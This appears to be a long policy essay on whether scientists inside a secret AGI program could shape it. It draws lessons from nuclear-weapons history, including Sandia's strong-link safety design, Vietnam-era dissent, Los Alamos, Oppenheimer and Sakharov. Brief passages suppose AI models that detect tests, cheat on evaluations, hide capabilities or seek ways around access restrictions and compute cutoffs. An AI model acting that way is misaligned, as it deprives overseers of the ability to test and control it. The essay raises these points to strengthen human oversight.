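At first Sandia did not know how its weapons would behave in a serious accident. Stan Spray, an engineer who led a separate group of safety assessors, had his staff burn and crush weapon parts to find out. They learned that a charred circuit board can start to conduct electricity, and that solder that melts and breaks a connection can flow back and restore it. No two accidents would damage a weapon in exactly the same way, so Stevens doubted that anyone could calculate the odds reliably and wanted parts that would fail predictably.

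The design that followed begins with a barrier around the detonators and the electronics that fire them. The Nuclear Weapon Archive compares the barrier to a moat, whose drawbridge is a sturdy switch called the strong link. The switch keeps outside electricity away from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of signals. Older safety switches responded to a simple 28-volt current, which a damaged aircraft could easily supply. In 1966, Peurifoy had suggested using a unique signal instead.

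The weak link sits inside the barrier and is a part the weapon needs in order to fire, such as a capacitor that stores the electrical charge. Designers build it to fail under less heat or force than would break the barrier or the strong link.

Suppose a bomber catches fire on a runway. Insulation burns off its wires, and current from the aircraft reaches the bomb. The strong link stays open because the current does not have the right pattern. As the fire grows hotter, it might eventually ruin the strong link, but the capacitor fails first, and without it the bomb cannot fire its detonators. The engineers need to be sure only that the capacitor will fail before the strong link, so they don't have to predict the fire in detail.

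The explosive could still burn or go off and scatter plutonium, so in 1972 Sandia and Los Alamos recommended one that is much harder to set off by accident.

### Peurifoy's campaign

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and read the accident reports, many of which he had not had access to before. He later said they "scared the hell out of me." He proposed fitting the new safety devices to older bombs that aircraft carried on alert.

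Sandia's managers rejected the idea in February 1974. Some argued that it would imply the laboratory had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. Peurifoy and his boss, Glenn Fowler, then briefed General Ernest Graves, who directed weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, but Graves did nothing.

On November 15, 1974, Fowler sent Graves a formal letter asking the government to retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon over the next decade and to replace four others with newer designs. Until then, he wanted aircraft on alert to carry the weapons only when national security absolutely required it.

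Officials could no longer say they had not been told. They asked for detailed safety studies of each weapon, which Stevens considers mostly a way to delay. Cotter, who had recalled Brumleve's paper, now held Walske's old position at the Pentagon. He and Graves were furious when they visited Sandia and saw the burned parts. Sandia went on to show the evidence to about 5,000 people by 1990, including generals and several civilian heads of the armed services.

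Money was one obstacle. The Pentagon accepted some of Sandia's recommendations in 1979, provided the work did not interfere with buying new weapons. A refit of the B28, a widely used hydrogen bomb, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the funds ran out. The risk also seemed less urgent because serious accidents had become rare after the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air in 1968. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles burned on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

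By 1988 Peurifoy was a vice president of Sandia, and his main worry was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers. He invited the council of senior officials that oversaw nuclear weapons to a briefing and got no reply. He then helped recruit Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, to lead a review of how the Energy Department managed weapon safety. Moe's panel warned that attention to safety had waned, but his briefings at the Pentagon changed nothing. In the spring of 1989, Sandia's departing president signed another warning. He had softened the draft and sent it to a less senior official to preserve good relations, but nobody answered it.

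A few weeks later, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague. Peurifoy briefed him, and Glenn offered to raise the matter with Energy Secretary James Watkins, whom he was about to see. Watkins then called in Moe. Moe wanted Peurifoy to come with him, but Peurifoy's superior refused to approve the travel money, and Sandia's new president wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting that day. Both relented after some discussion.

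In May 1990 The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had kept the missile on alert despite the laboratories' concerns. The House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists, Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to investigate. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert temporarily in June and permanently in December. The panel reported that same month and recommended modern safety features throughout the arsenal. Drell told Congress that people in the laboratories had raised the alarm, but that there had been no effective way to get their warnings to the top.

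### Where the engineers had power

Peurifoy had been much more successful with new weapons. No new weapon could enter service without his signature, and he refused to sign the release of any that lacked the strong-link and weak-link system. By his account, the first bombs with the full system arrived in 1976, three years after his promotion. By the late 1980s, newer designs had replaced most of the weapon types named in Fowler's letter.

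His signature gave him technical authority over new weapons, but not over weapons the armed services already held. For those he had to persuade people, which took 16 years. But the new weapons were also an easier case, because the Air Force accepted safety devices as long as it did not have to pay for them, modify its aircraft or give crews extra tasks. Without the Air Force's goodwill, he might have lost his power to refuse.

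Peurifoy's success in getting the SRAM-A taken off alert may have mattered less than it seems. Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written by critics of the laboratories after the Cold War, credits much of the improvement in safety to the retirement of old weapons. President George H. W. Bush took all American bombers off alert in September 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, so the missile would have stayed on alert only about 15 months longer if Cheney had done nothing. The safety devices in new weapons, by contrast, protected people for decades.

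The Los Alamos Study Group also argues that safety upgrades to nuclear weapons bought far less safety per dollar than other federal spending. That may be true of an arsenal that no longer contained its most dangerous weapons, but it is less convincing for the 1970s, when Spray's experiments had shown that nobody could predict how the older weapons would behave in a fire.

Moe thinks that Peurifoy would have achieved less by resigning to campaign in public, because he would have lost his clearance and his power to refuse new weapons. Peurifoy himself told the journalist Eric Schlosser that he regretted not being braver. He eventually needed a senator, a newspaper and outside physicists with clearances to move the older weapons, and they needed the evidence that he and his colleagues had spent years collecting.

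### How far to trust the pattern

In these cases, insiders had more success changing how the government built a weapon than whether it built or used one. Even engineering changes came slowly for weapons already in service.

Insiders' influence seems to have depended mostly on how much the people in charge would lose from a change, and the distinction between policy and engineering may not be the real explanation. Taking a missile off alert required no new engineering, but it somewhat reduced the Air Force's readiness, and the Air Force fought it. The JASON study of 1995 dealt with nuclear testing, which is a policy question, and it helped because President Clinton already wanted a test ban.

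Three famous cases are also a poor sample, because quiet successes may stay secret. In the 1950s and 1960s, the heads of the Strategic Air Command wanted a 60-megaton bomb, and the United States never built one. If scientists inside the program helped prevent it, that should count as a success. Stevens's history also has a secret version, and he tells readers with clearances that it includes the outcomes of some disputes he had to leave out of the public one.

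The record can also be biased toward successes. Sandia's story is well known partly because its engineers won and then wrote about it. An engineer who raised a similar concern and gave up a year later probably left no written account. Secrecy makes it hard to say which bias is larger, so the cases are better evidence of how insiders influenced programs than of how often they did.

### Why AI would be harder

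Sandia's engineers could study accidents one at a time. By 1968 more than a thousand weapons had been involved in accidents or lesser incidents, and none had caused a nuclear explosion. Spray could also burn circuit boards repeatedly in his laboratory and see what happened, because solder melted there the same way it would in a burning bomber.

A safety researcher can also test a model repeatedly, but the model may detect the test, and its first serious failure could come too late for anyone to correct the design. Gibbons adds that the harm from a model comes after its release, when people misuse it at scale. Sandia's engineers, by contrast, knew who would have the bombs and roughly what might happen to the weapons.

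AGI systems could also change faster than weapons did. A bomb that was unsafe in 1974 was no more powerful in 1990, so a 16-year delay in fixing it exposed people to roughly the same danger each year. An AGI program could replace its models several times in two years, and each replacement might be more capable, so a researcher who took even one year to get a fault fixed might be too late.

One part of Sandia's method could still apply to AI. Its engineers stopped trying to predict every accident and built barriers that would hold in accidents they had not imagined. Safety researchers could similarly restrict what a model can reach and arrange for it to lose access to computing power if its monitoring fails. These measures would be less reliable than a strong link, because a model, unlike a fire, might look for a way around them.

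### What would show real influence

A program could easily produce signs of scientists' influence that mean little. Sandia briefed thousands of people while old weapons stayed on alert, and officials repeatedly ordered studies without acting on them. For a researcher considering an AGI program, the number of safety meetings or a promise that safety comes first would likewise be weak evidence of influence.

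Better evidence would be a disruptive decision that managers had opposed until safety staff objected, such as stopping a training run for a month or withdrawing a model that the military was already using. A withdrawal would be especially convincing, because Sandia's engineers had the most trouble with weapons already in service. Dated records of the objection, the managers' first answer and the final decision would help show that the objection caused the change.

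A recruit who learns who can stop a training run could also ask whether that person has ever done it and, if so, how long the work stopped and whether they still have the job. The time between the first report of a fault and its repair also matters, and should be much shorter than the time until the next model.

Without revealing how its models work, a classified program could publish the number of safety objections each year, how many led to a change, and how long the changes took. Somebody outside the program's management would have to check the figures. In 1989 Energy Department officials tried to describe the SRAM-A missile's problems in the annual safety report to the president, and Pentagon officials held up the report for more than three months.

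## Whether belonging changes a scientist's judgement

Robert Peurifoy argued for 16 years that the same older bombs were not safe enough, and working at Sandia never changed his mind. A program full of people like him would be hard to run, but managers rarely need to dismiss such people, because those who join an organization often start to object less, or only to smaller things.

### Sharing power and sharing its appearance

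In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the sociologist Philip Selznick described one way this happens. The Authority was a federal corporation created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. Selznick defined co-optation as an organization absorbing new people into its leadership or policymaking as a means of "averting threats to its stability or existence."

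Selznick described "formal co-optation", in which an organization openly gives outsiders a place but keeps the decisions for itself. The outsiders make the organization look legitimate and do some of its work. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority encouraged farmers to form county associations that helped run its fertilizer trials, but agents of the state agricultural colleges largely controlled the associations.

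In informal co-optation, an organization actually shares power with a group strong enough to harm it, usually without admitting it. The Authority shared power this way with the colleges and their ally the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. It changed its own policies in exchange for their support. Some of its officials had wanted to keep wide strips of land around the new reservoirs in public ownership, but the agricultural staff wanted private farmers to have as much of that land as possible, and they largely got their way. The Authority also took the colleges' side against a federal agency that helped poor farmers.

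Historians still argue about the case. *Power Plays*, a later history, puts more emphasis on political conflict and domination in the Authority's early years. But *Desperately Seeking Selznick* used five years of performance data from 500 organizations and found support for the general idea, since outside partners could bias an organization's actions toward its more advantaged clients.

A government AGI program would be practicing formal co-optation if it created a safety council whose members read test results, met the director every month and explained the program to Congress, while the director alone decided what to train. On Selznick's account, researchers would get real power only if their absence could harm the program, which is another reason for them to bargain as a group before joining.

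### The favorite dove

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States got deeper into the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war spoke up, but Thomson (1968) argues in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* that their colleagues neutralized them by making them feel at home. This suited both groups, because the doubters wanted to stay and the officials who supported the war wanted a clear conscience.

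George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate. Each time the government considered escalating, somebody asked Ball to make the case against it, and then the government escalated. Thomson assumes Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and the others felt good because they had given his side a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Thomson admits he enjoyed being called his own boss's "favorite dove."

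The government also assigned its doubters to public relations, since they were the best at calming other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days answering critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

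An AGI program would have an obvious reason to send safety researchers of this kind to reassure worried senators, who would find them more believable than the head of training. This would leave the researchers less time to work on the models.

Thomson concedes that the war might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. A tolerated dissenter may slow things down in ways nobody can see afterward. But being heard is poor evidence that a dissenter is having this effect, because Ball's colleagues heard him regularly and the war still got worse.

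### Why each silence can be reasonable

Thomson's best-known idea is the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable asset is a reputation for being effective, and those who object too often lose it. Officials therefore give way on today's issue to keep their influence over the next one. If they resigned, they would lose even the small chance of preventing something bad. Thomson saw this even in senior men whose wealth and place in history were already secure.

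The reasoning is sound for any one decision, which is why intelligent people fall for it. Suppose a program plans to train five models, each more dangerous than the last, and a safety researcher can make only one serious objection before the managers stop consulting them. The objection is less likely to succeed with each model, because Thomson is probably right that people who have taken part in a series of decisions find it harder to repudiate those decisions. The numbers below are invented.

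| Model | Harm at stake (first model = 1) | Chance that an objection succeeds | Expected value of objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 24% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 18% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 12% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 6% | 0.12 |

The last column is the value of objecting, calculated as the harm multiplied by the chance of preventing it. An objection to the second model is worth as much as an objection to the first, and an objection to the third is worth only a tenth less, so neither delay looks like cowardice. But by the fifth model an objection has lost 60 percent of its original value, and if the researcher lets that model pass too, the remaining value is lost.

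The researcher may not notice the loss. If they assume their chance of success will stay the same, waiting always looks like a gain. At the third model, for example, they would expect an objection to the fourth to be worth 0.315 (1.75 times 18 percent), which is more than the 0.27 for objecting now. They would make the same mistake at the fourth.

Waiting to object is the right choice when a researcher's influence is growing. Peurifoy could block unsafe new weapons only because he had stayed long enough to reach a job where his signature was required, while a recruit who objects in the first month may achieve nothing. Decisions that require the program to give something up are better evidence of growing influence than meetings are.

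### What secrets do to listening

In late 1968, Daniel Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser, about the security clearances he was going to receive. Ellsberg was an analyst who had worked on Vietnam for the Pentagon and the RAND Corporation, and he later leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the war. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from his memoir.

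Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would first be exhilarated by so much secret information, and then, for about two weeks, feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without it. After that he would forget that he had ever lacked the information and think everyone else was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that secret reports are often wrong and can mislead as badly as a newspaper.

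In the meantime he would find it hard to learn from anyone without the same clearances. When they advised him, he would wonder whether they would give the same advice if they knew what he knew. That question is so tiring to answer that people stop asking it and stop listening. People with clearances also have to lie about what they know, so they come to see outsiders mainly as people to manage. Ellsberg said he had seen this in his superiors, his colleagues and himself, and that the danger was to "become something like a moron."

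Discounting outsiders' views is partly good reasoning. Someone who has watched a secret model cheat on its tests should give less weight to an outsider who thinks the tests are fine. The mistake is to discount outsiders on questions that the secrets don't affect, such as whether a small group under pressure is likely to fool itself. Garwin and Bethe made better use of their clearances, through which they learned that nothing secret in the Army's missile defense plans undermined the public objections. If a researcher needed Ellsberg's two or three years to recognize this mistake, several generations of models could be built in the meantime.

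Ellsberg also thought that keeping secrets becomes part of people's identity. *Daniel Ellsberg Wants More Leaks*, a post on Outside the Beltway, quotes him as writing that people spend a lifetime proving they can be trusted and can lose track of a higher responsibility as citizens. The post agrees, but points out that most people with clearances see very little secret information and almost none see what Ellsberg saw. His warning therefore applies more to the few researchers who would see a program's most important results than to a tester confined to one compartment, who is more likely to assume that somebody higher up knows something reassuring.

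### Los Alamos after the German threat had gone

Many of the scientists who went to Los Alamos wanted to stop Hitler from getting an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies knew that Germany was not close to having one. If belonging to the project had not affected people's judgment, some of them should at least have reconsidered.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team, did leave. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay written about 40 years later, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. They were allies at the time, and thousands of Russians were dying every day. When Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

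Rotblat recorded why others stayed. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some put the debate off until after the war, because they believed the bomb would save American lives in the fight against Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

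Rotblat's colleagues could not learn from his example because they were not told why he left. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily showed that the accusation was false, although he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe. The chief still insisted that he tell nobody his reasons, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland.

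Rotblat had worked in the group of Robert Wilson, a young American physicist who ran the laboratory's cyclotron. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's transcript of the documentary *Day After Trinity*, Wilson says he wishes he had walked away when Germany was defeated, and he did not know "of a single instance" of anyone leaving or suggesting it. He was talking about the spring of 1945, some months after Rotblat had gone. Still, Rotblat had left for the same reason, and apparently Wilson never counted him.

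Wilson did try to get people to think. In early 1945 he put up notices for a meeting about the "impact of the gadget," as they called the bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, he remembered J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warning him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held it anyway, and Oppenheimer came and dominated it.

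The scientists discussed why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer pointed out that countries were about to found the United Nations in San Francisco. He argued that if they didn't know an atomic bomb was possible, they would plan a peace that didn't account for it, and the military might keep the bomb secret afterward. The scientists accepted this, and everyone went back to work harder than before.

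The scientists had good reason to accept the argument, but it came with a deadline. Delegates signed the United Nations charter on June 26, 1945, and the first atomic test took place on July 16. The bomb was too late for the purpose that had justified continuing, just as it had been too late for the war against Germany, yet work continued without a pause. The group had also hoped for a demonstration, but three weeks after the test the United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima.

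Wilson and his colleagues don't seem to have changed their beliefs about war. Wilson had been a pacifist before the project and returned to pacifism after it. He says that walking away would have fitted everything he believed before, during and after the war, but it "simply was not in the air." He was working almost every night until he was ready to drop. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist on the project and the director's brother, remembered that nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered, because "the machinery had caught us in its trap." Thomson also blamed exhaustion for much of what went wrong over Vietnam. A program could therefore keep scientists doing work that conflicts with their beliefs, without changing those beliefs, by keeping them too busy to think about the conflict.

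J. Robert Oppenheimer may be a better case of changed judgment. In the second part of *The Day after Trinity*, his brother says that Oppenheimer told him after the war that there was no time to educate the public and that he had to change things from within. Wilson had admired Oppenheimer as a voice for peace and was horrified when he took up what Wilson considered a militaristic answer to the Soviet Union. Wilson thought that Oppenheimer became more like his old self after he lost his clearance in 1954. But this is the opinion of a friend who disagreed with him, and the Soviet Union had given people real reasons to change their minds.

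### How Livermore's scientists saw their work

Hugh Gusterson was an antinuclear activist before he became an anthropologist. In the 1980s he debated a weapons designer from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, liked him, and decided to study the people who worked there. He spent two and a half years studying them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). Because he had no clearance, he could enter little more than the laboratory's cafeteria. He instead interviewed dozens of scientists, shared houses with laboratory employees, and met others at churches, in bars and through the laboratory's sports league.

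Gusterson had expected to find conservatives at the nuclear weapons laboratory but found more liberals, some of whom had marched against the Vietnam War. They seldom said they had joined to design nuclear weapons. They had liked the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment. Those who became designers could spend 18 months preparing for a single underground test, sometimes working 80 hours a week. In an interview, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), Gusterson said that a test that went as predicted also helped convince them that they controlled the weapons. In a passage of his book reprinted by the Los Alamos Study Group, he writes that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements."

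The weapons scientists justified their work by saying that nuclear weapons prevent wars. Some even thought it more ethical than designing conventional weapons, because armies kill people with land mines and napalm, while they believed nobody would ever use the nuclear bombs. One man who had protested against the Vietnam War reasoned this way when he left graduate school and found few jobs in physics.

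In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson recalls asking nuclear weapons scientists whether they had thought about the ethics of their job. Many told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about it and their colleagues did not. He concluded that people did worry about ethics but that the laboratory gave them nowhere to discuss it together.

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately have a doubt and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they don't share it. It can keep a whole laboratory quiet without changing anyone's opinion. An AGI program could be especially prone to it because need-to-know rules would give people a good excuse not to ask what a colleague thinks. An anonymous vote on whether the next model is safe enough to train would help if the staff could see the totals.

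Paul Brown, who worked at Livermore, objected to the idea that weapons scientists had stopped thinking. In *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (1989), he says that they thought about the policy issues much more than the public did, and that the protesters at the gates made him consider the ethics more thoroughly, which strengthened his convictions. He complained that critics avoided answering scientists' arguments by inventing theories about their motives.

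Brown had evidence of Livermore's independence. While the laboratory was designing the warhead for the MX missile, its analysts told a commission that every proposal for basing the missile was flawed. Its experts also concluded that Soviet nuclear tests were consistent with a treaty limit, while the Reagan administration was saying that the Soviets had probably broken it. After a senior manager, Roy Woodruff, discussed this with a reporter, the energy secretary phoned him at 5:30 in the morning to ask how he dared. Woodruff replied that he worked for the University of California, which ran the laboratory, and the secretary apologized.

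These scientists had clearly kept their judgment about missiles and treaties, but none of the examples involved telling the government that it should not have a weapons laboratory or a new warhead. A safety researcher could likewise stay unafraid to say whether a particular test is good, but gradually stop asking whether anyone should train the model.

### Learning or capture

People who join a secret program get new information, and some of them should change their minds because of it. A researcher might find that the safeguards work better than outsiders think, or that the Chinese program is closer to AGI. Outsiders can't tell whether a researcher changed their mind because of what they learned or because they came to like their colleagues.

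Gusterson is a useful case because his feelings about nuclear weapons changed without his seeing any classified evidence. He says that he absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb and stopped having nightmares about nuclear war. He did learn a great deal about the people in charge of the weapons, which may partly explain the change. His conclusions may have changed less than his feelings did. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that he came to see the work as "important and honorable," but in the passage it quotes from his book, those words describe what the Livermore designer believed. Years later he ended his talk by asking his audience whether they really shared the scientists' faith that the missiles would stay in their silos.

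His fieldwork cannot show how much the laboratory changed its recruits, because he met them after they had joined. Most people who found the work unacceptable would not have applied, and some who came to find it unacceptable would have quit. A laboratory could therefore end up full of people who are comfortable with bombs even if it changed nobody's opinion.

The rest of the evidence is mostly memoir. Wilson put the attendance at his meeting at 30 to 50 people in the film and about 20 in the interview. Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025) that the circumstances of Rotblat's departure were "far more complicated" than Rotblat's own moralistic account, though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also finds papers inconsistent with parts of that account. Ellsberg says in *Secrets* that he had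 thought through his speech to Kissinger beforehand, so the version in the book may be neater than what he said. All of these men came to regret something, and people with no regrets have less reason to write about how an institution changed them.

Outsiders conform too. Before his debate, Gusterson had devoted his life to undoing the work of people he had never met. He concludes in *Nuclear Rites* that the protesters and the scientists were alike in surprising ways. A critic of AI companies who announced that a new model was safer than expected might lose friends, followers and donations, and could fall into their own effectiveness trap. Staying outside therefore exposes a researcher's judgment to different pressures rather than preserving it, though outside critics have the advantage of being able to argue with each other in public.

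Probability theory offers a partial test of whether evidence explains a change in judgement. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the program will lose control of a model. Secret evidence might raise that to 30 percent or lower it to 10, but if those outcomes are equally likely, the average is still 20. Nobody can rationally expect new evidence to shift their estimate in a particular direction on average, because they should then change the estimate now. A researcher who expects, before joining, that two years inside will make them calmer is therefore expecting something other than evidence to change their judgement.

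The test works less well for a group. If 50 researchers join and 45 become less worried, those 45 may all have seen the same reassuring result. It would help to know whether they also became more tolerant of risk, because secret evidence can justify changing someone's estimate of the danger but has much less bearing on how much danger the public should have to accept.

### Writing down the conditions first

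Researchers can make capture easier to detect by writing down, before they start work, their estimate of the main risks and the evidence that would raise or lower it. At the same time, they can write a set of hypothetical cases, such as a model that hides a capability in two tests out of a hundred, and decide whether they would stop training in each. A year later, they decide the same cases again without looking at their old answers. If they would now continue where they once would have stopped, the change can't be due to the facts of the case, which are identical. They may have learned something general about how such faults turn out, but they should have to say what it was.

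Exit conditions are the most useful thing to write down. Many scientists joined Los Alamos because of the threat from Germany, so they had an exit condition in mind, but they never committed to leaving if that threat ended. As their old reasons for staying expired, they found new ones. If they had written the condition down, they could still have stayed, but they would have had to explain why the new reason was good enough.

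A good condition for leaving must be one the researcher will be able to observe. Rotblat knew by late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, while Wilson recalled understanding this at the end of the war. "I will leave if the program becomes reckless" is too vague, and "I will leave if the president ignores a warning" may depend on a meeting the researcher is not cleared to know about. A researcher could check whether managers had let the safety team test each new model before the military used it, or whether a safety objection had delayed anything in the first 18 months.

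The researcher should give a copy of their conditions to someone outside the program before receiving a clearance, while the text still contains nothing secret. Afterward, secrecy rules might prevent the researcher from explaining which condition the program had broken, as such rules prevented Rotblat from giving his reason for leaving. The outside person could still ask every six months whether the researcher would join again today, and could learn something even from a refusal to answer. If a condition turns out to be mistaken, the researcher should change it before the program breaks it, and record why.

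People can reinterpret anything they have written, and a manager who knew the conditions could avoid breaking their exact terms. A fixed two-year term, with an outside job to return to, would help because scientists would leave unless they decided to stay. Thomson tells a story in which an elderly Henry Stimson, the former secretary of war, was asked how to bring peace to the world. Stimson said to bring in able men who believed in peace, work them until they no longer did, throw them out, and bring in others. However, short terms would remove people like Peurifoy, whose campaign depended on decades of experience.

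Thomson, Rotblat and Gusterson wrote about officials and weapons scientists, so applying their conclusions to AI laboratories takes some guesswork. The nearest AI evidence is also personal testimony, such as Bengio's admission that he once played down the risks to keep doing work he loved. The recent resignations from AI laboratories show that some people speak out despite belonging, but they are little evidence of how belonging affects the people who stayed.

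To measure the effect, somebody would have to question recruits before they joined an AI laboratory and again at intervals, including after they left. The study would need a comparison group of similar researchers who had turned down offers or failed to get in, because views about AI change as the technology does. It would also have to follow outside critics in the same way. A government program could make the study part of its hiring process, with an independent university keeping the answers. Recruits could ask for such a study before they accept.

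## Whether an insider can object or resign and be heard

A researcher who sees a program break one of those written conditions can complain or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit, and asked when each leads a failing organization to improve.

Albert Hirschman wanted to explain why Nigeria's state railways stayed bad even though trucks were taking their customers. The government covered the losses, so the managers felt little pressure to improve, and the customers who switched to trucks were the ones who would otherwise have complained the loudest.

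Voice and exit can also strengthen each other. Managers take a complaint more seriously from someone who might leave, and a departure has more effect if people notice it and know the reason. Hirschman had read Thomson's account of the officials who doubted the Vietnam War. He thought that when they settled into the role of house dissenter, they gave up their best weapon in advance, the threat to resign in protest.

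Some organizations produce things that nobody can escape, and a researcher who left an AGI program would still have to live with whatever it built. Hirschman expected members of such organizations to stay too long, because they fear that things will get even worse without them. He thought it made sense for those who do leave to denounce the organization and fight it from outside, but a classified program would forbid much of that.

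### How secrecy weakens both

A government AGI program, like the Nigerian railways, would be publicly funded, and it would have no customers to lose. Resignations could hurt it only by depriving it of skills or by embarrassing it. Secrecy removes most of the embarrassment, since outsiders may not learn that anyone has left, let alone why. Even colleagues may hear a false reason, as Rotblat's did. Managers know this, so they have less to fear when someone threatens to resign.

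Complaining is also harder when people cannot share their findings. If six testers in separate compartments each have one worrying result, each might not learn about the other five, and a manager can tell each of them that they lack the full picture.

A secret objection can still work if enough senior people are ready to leave over it. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency began collecting communications and data about them without court orders, and very few members of Congress knew. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter in July 2003 saying he was "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. The secrecy rules barred him from consulting his staff or a lawyer, and the program continued after his letter.

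In March 2004 the Justice Department concluded that part of the same program had no legal basis, but President Bush renewed it anyway. James Comey, the acting attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, prepared to resign along with several colleagues, and Bush agreed to change the program. The public knew nothing about the dispute, but it would certainly have noticed if the leaders of the Justice Department had resigned in an election year. Few safety researchers are that prominent. The lawyers' objection also had a legal basis, which a researcher's objection to a dangerous but legal model would lack.

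### What happened to Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against the hydrogen bomb in secret and at its request. By late 1953 he was running the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and consulted for the government only occasionally. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to keep secrets from Oppenheimer, and the Commission suspended his clearance in December.

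Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his Communist friends and relatives. The last one accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb, both before and after Truman approved it, and of discouraging other scientists from working on it. The hearing took almost four weeks in April and May 1954. His lawyers had no clearances and could not see some of the documents that the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer used against him. The FBI listened to his calls with his lawyers and passed what it heard to the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss.

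The three-member board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and good at keeping secrets, but two members still voted against him. They called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing as to raise a doubt" about his future role, and complained that he had not enthusiastically supported the project even after it became national policy.

On June 29, 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to uphold the decision against Oppenheimer's security clearance, a day before his contract would have expired. The majority cited his associations and character rather than the hydrogen bomb charge. Its evidence included lies he had told security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviet Union. The commission had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947, but his advice had since made him powerful enemies, who read the old file differently. Many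 AI researchers have a foreign co-author or an old visa problem in their files, which could be used against them in the same way.

Oppenheimer kept his job in Princeton but lost nearly all his influence on nuclear policy. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair and had broken the commission's own rules.

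### What happened to Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov was as valuable to the Soviet hydrogen bomb program as anyone in it, and for years he objected only from inside. In 1958 he estimated that fallout from each megaton of nuclear testing would kill about 10,000 people over thousands of years. He persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, to ask Nikita Khrushchev to postpone a series of tests, but Khrushchev refused. In 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note opposing new tests. Khrushchev lectured him in front of the other lunch guests about leaving politics to politicians, and Sakharov went back to work on the tests.

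The next year Sakharov tried to stop a test he thought duplicated another one. He appealed to the minister in charge and then telephoned Khrushchev, but the test went ahead and he wept at his desk. He had more success when he urged the same minister to revive a Western proposal to ban all tests except those underground. The Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1963. Sakharov was proud of his part in it, although Khrushchev had his own reasons for wanting an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis.

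In July 1967 Sakharov sent the Soviet leadership a secret letter supporting an agreement with the United States to limit missile defenses. Officials refused his request to publish an article on the subject. In 1968 he let a long essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom circulate privately, and *The New York Times* printed it that July. Officials then barred him from the secret city where he had worked for 18 years.

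Leaving the program made Sakharov far better known than his objections inside it had. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, but the Soviet government would not let him travel to collect it, on the grounds that he knew state secrets. In 1980 it exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, for almost seven years. The United States would not do that to a physicist, but the order of events could easily be similar. An insider makes a secret request, the program denies permission to publish, and the insider loses access after the first public statement.

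### The lawful channels

An American employee with a security clearance may report a concern to a supervisor, an inspector general or, under certain rules, Congress. Giving classified information to a journalist can be a crime, even if the information reveals a serious danger.

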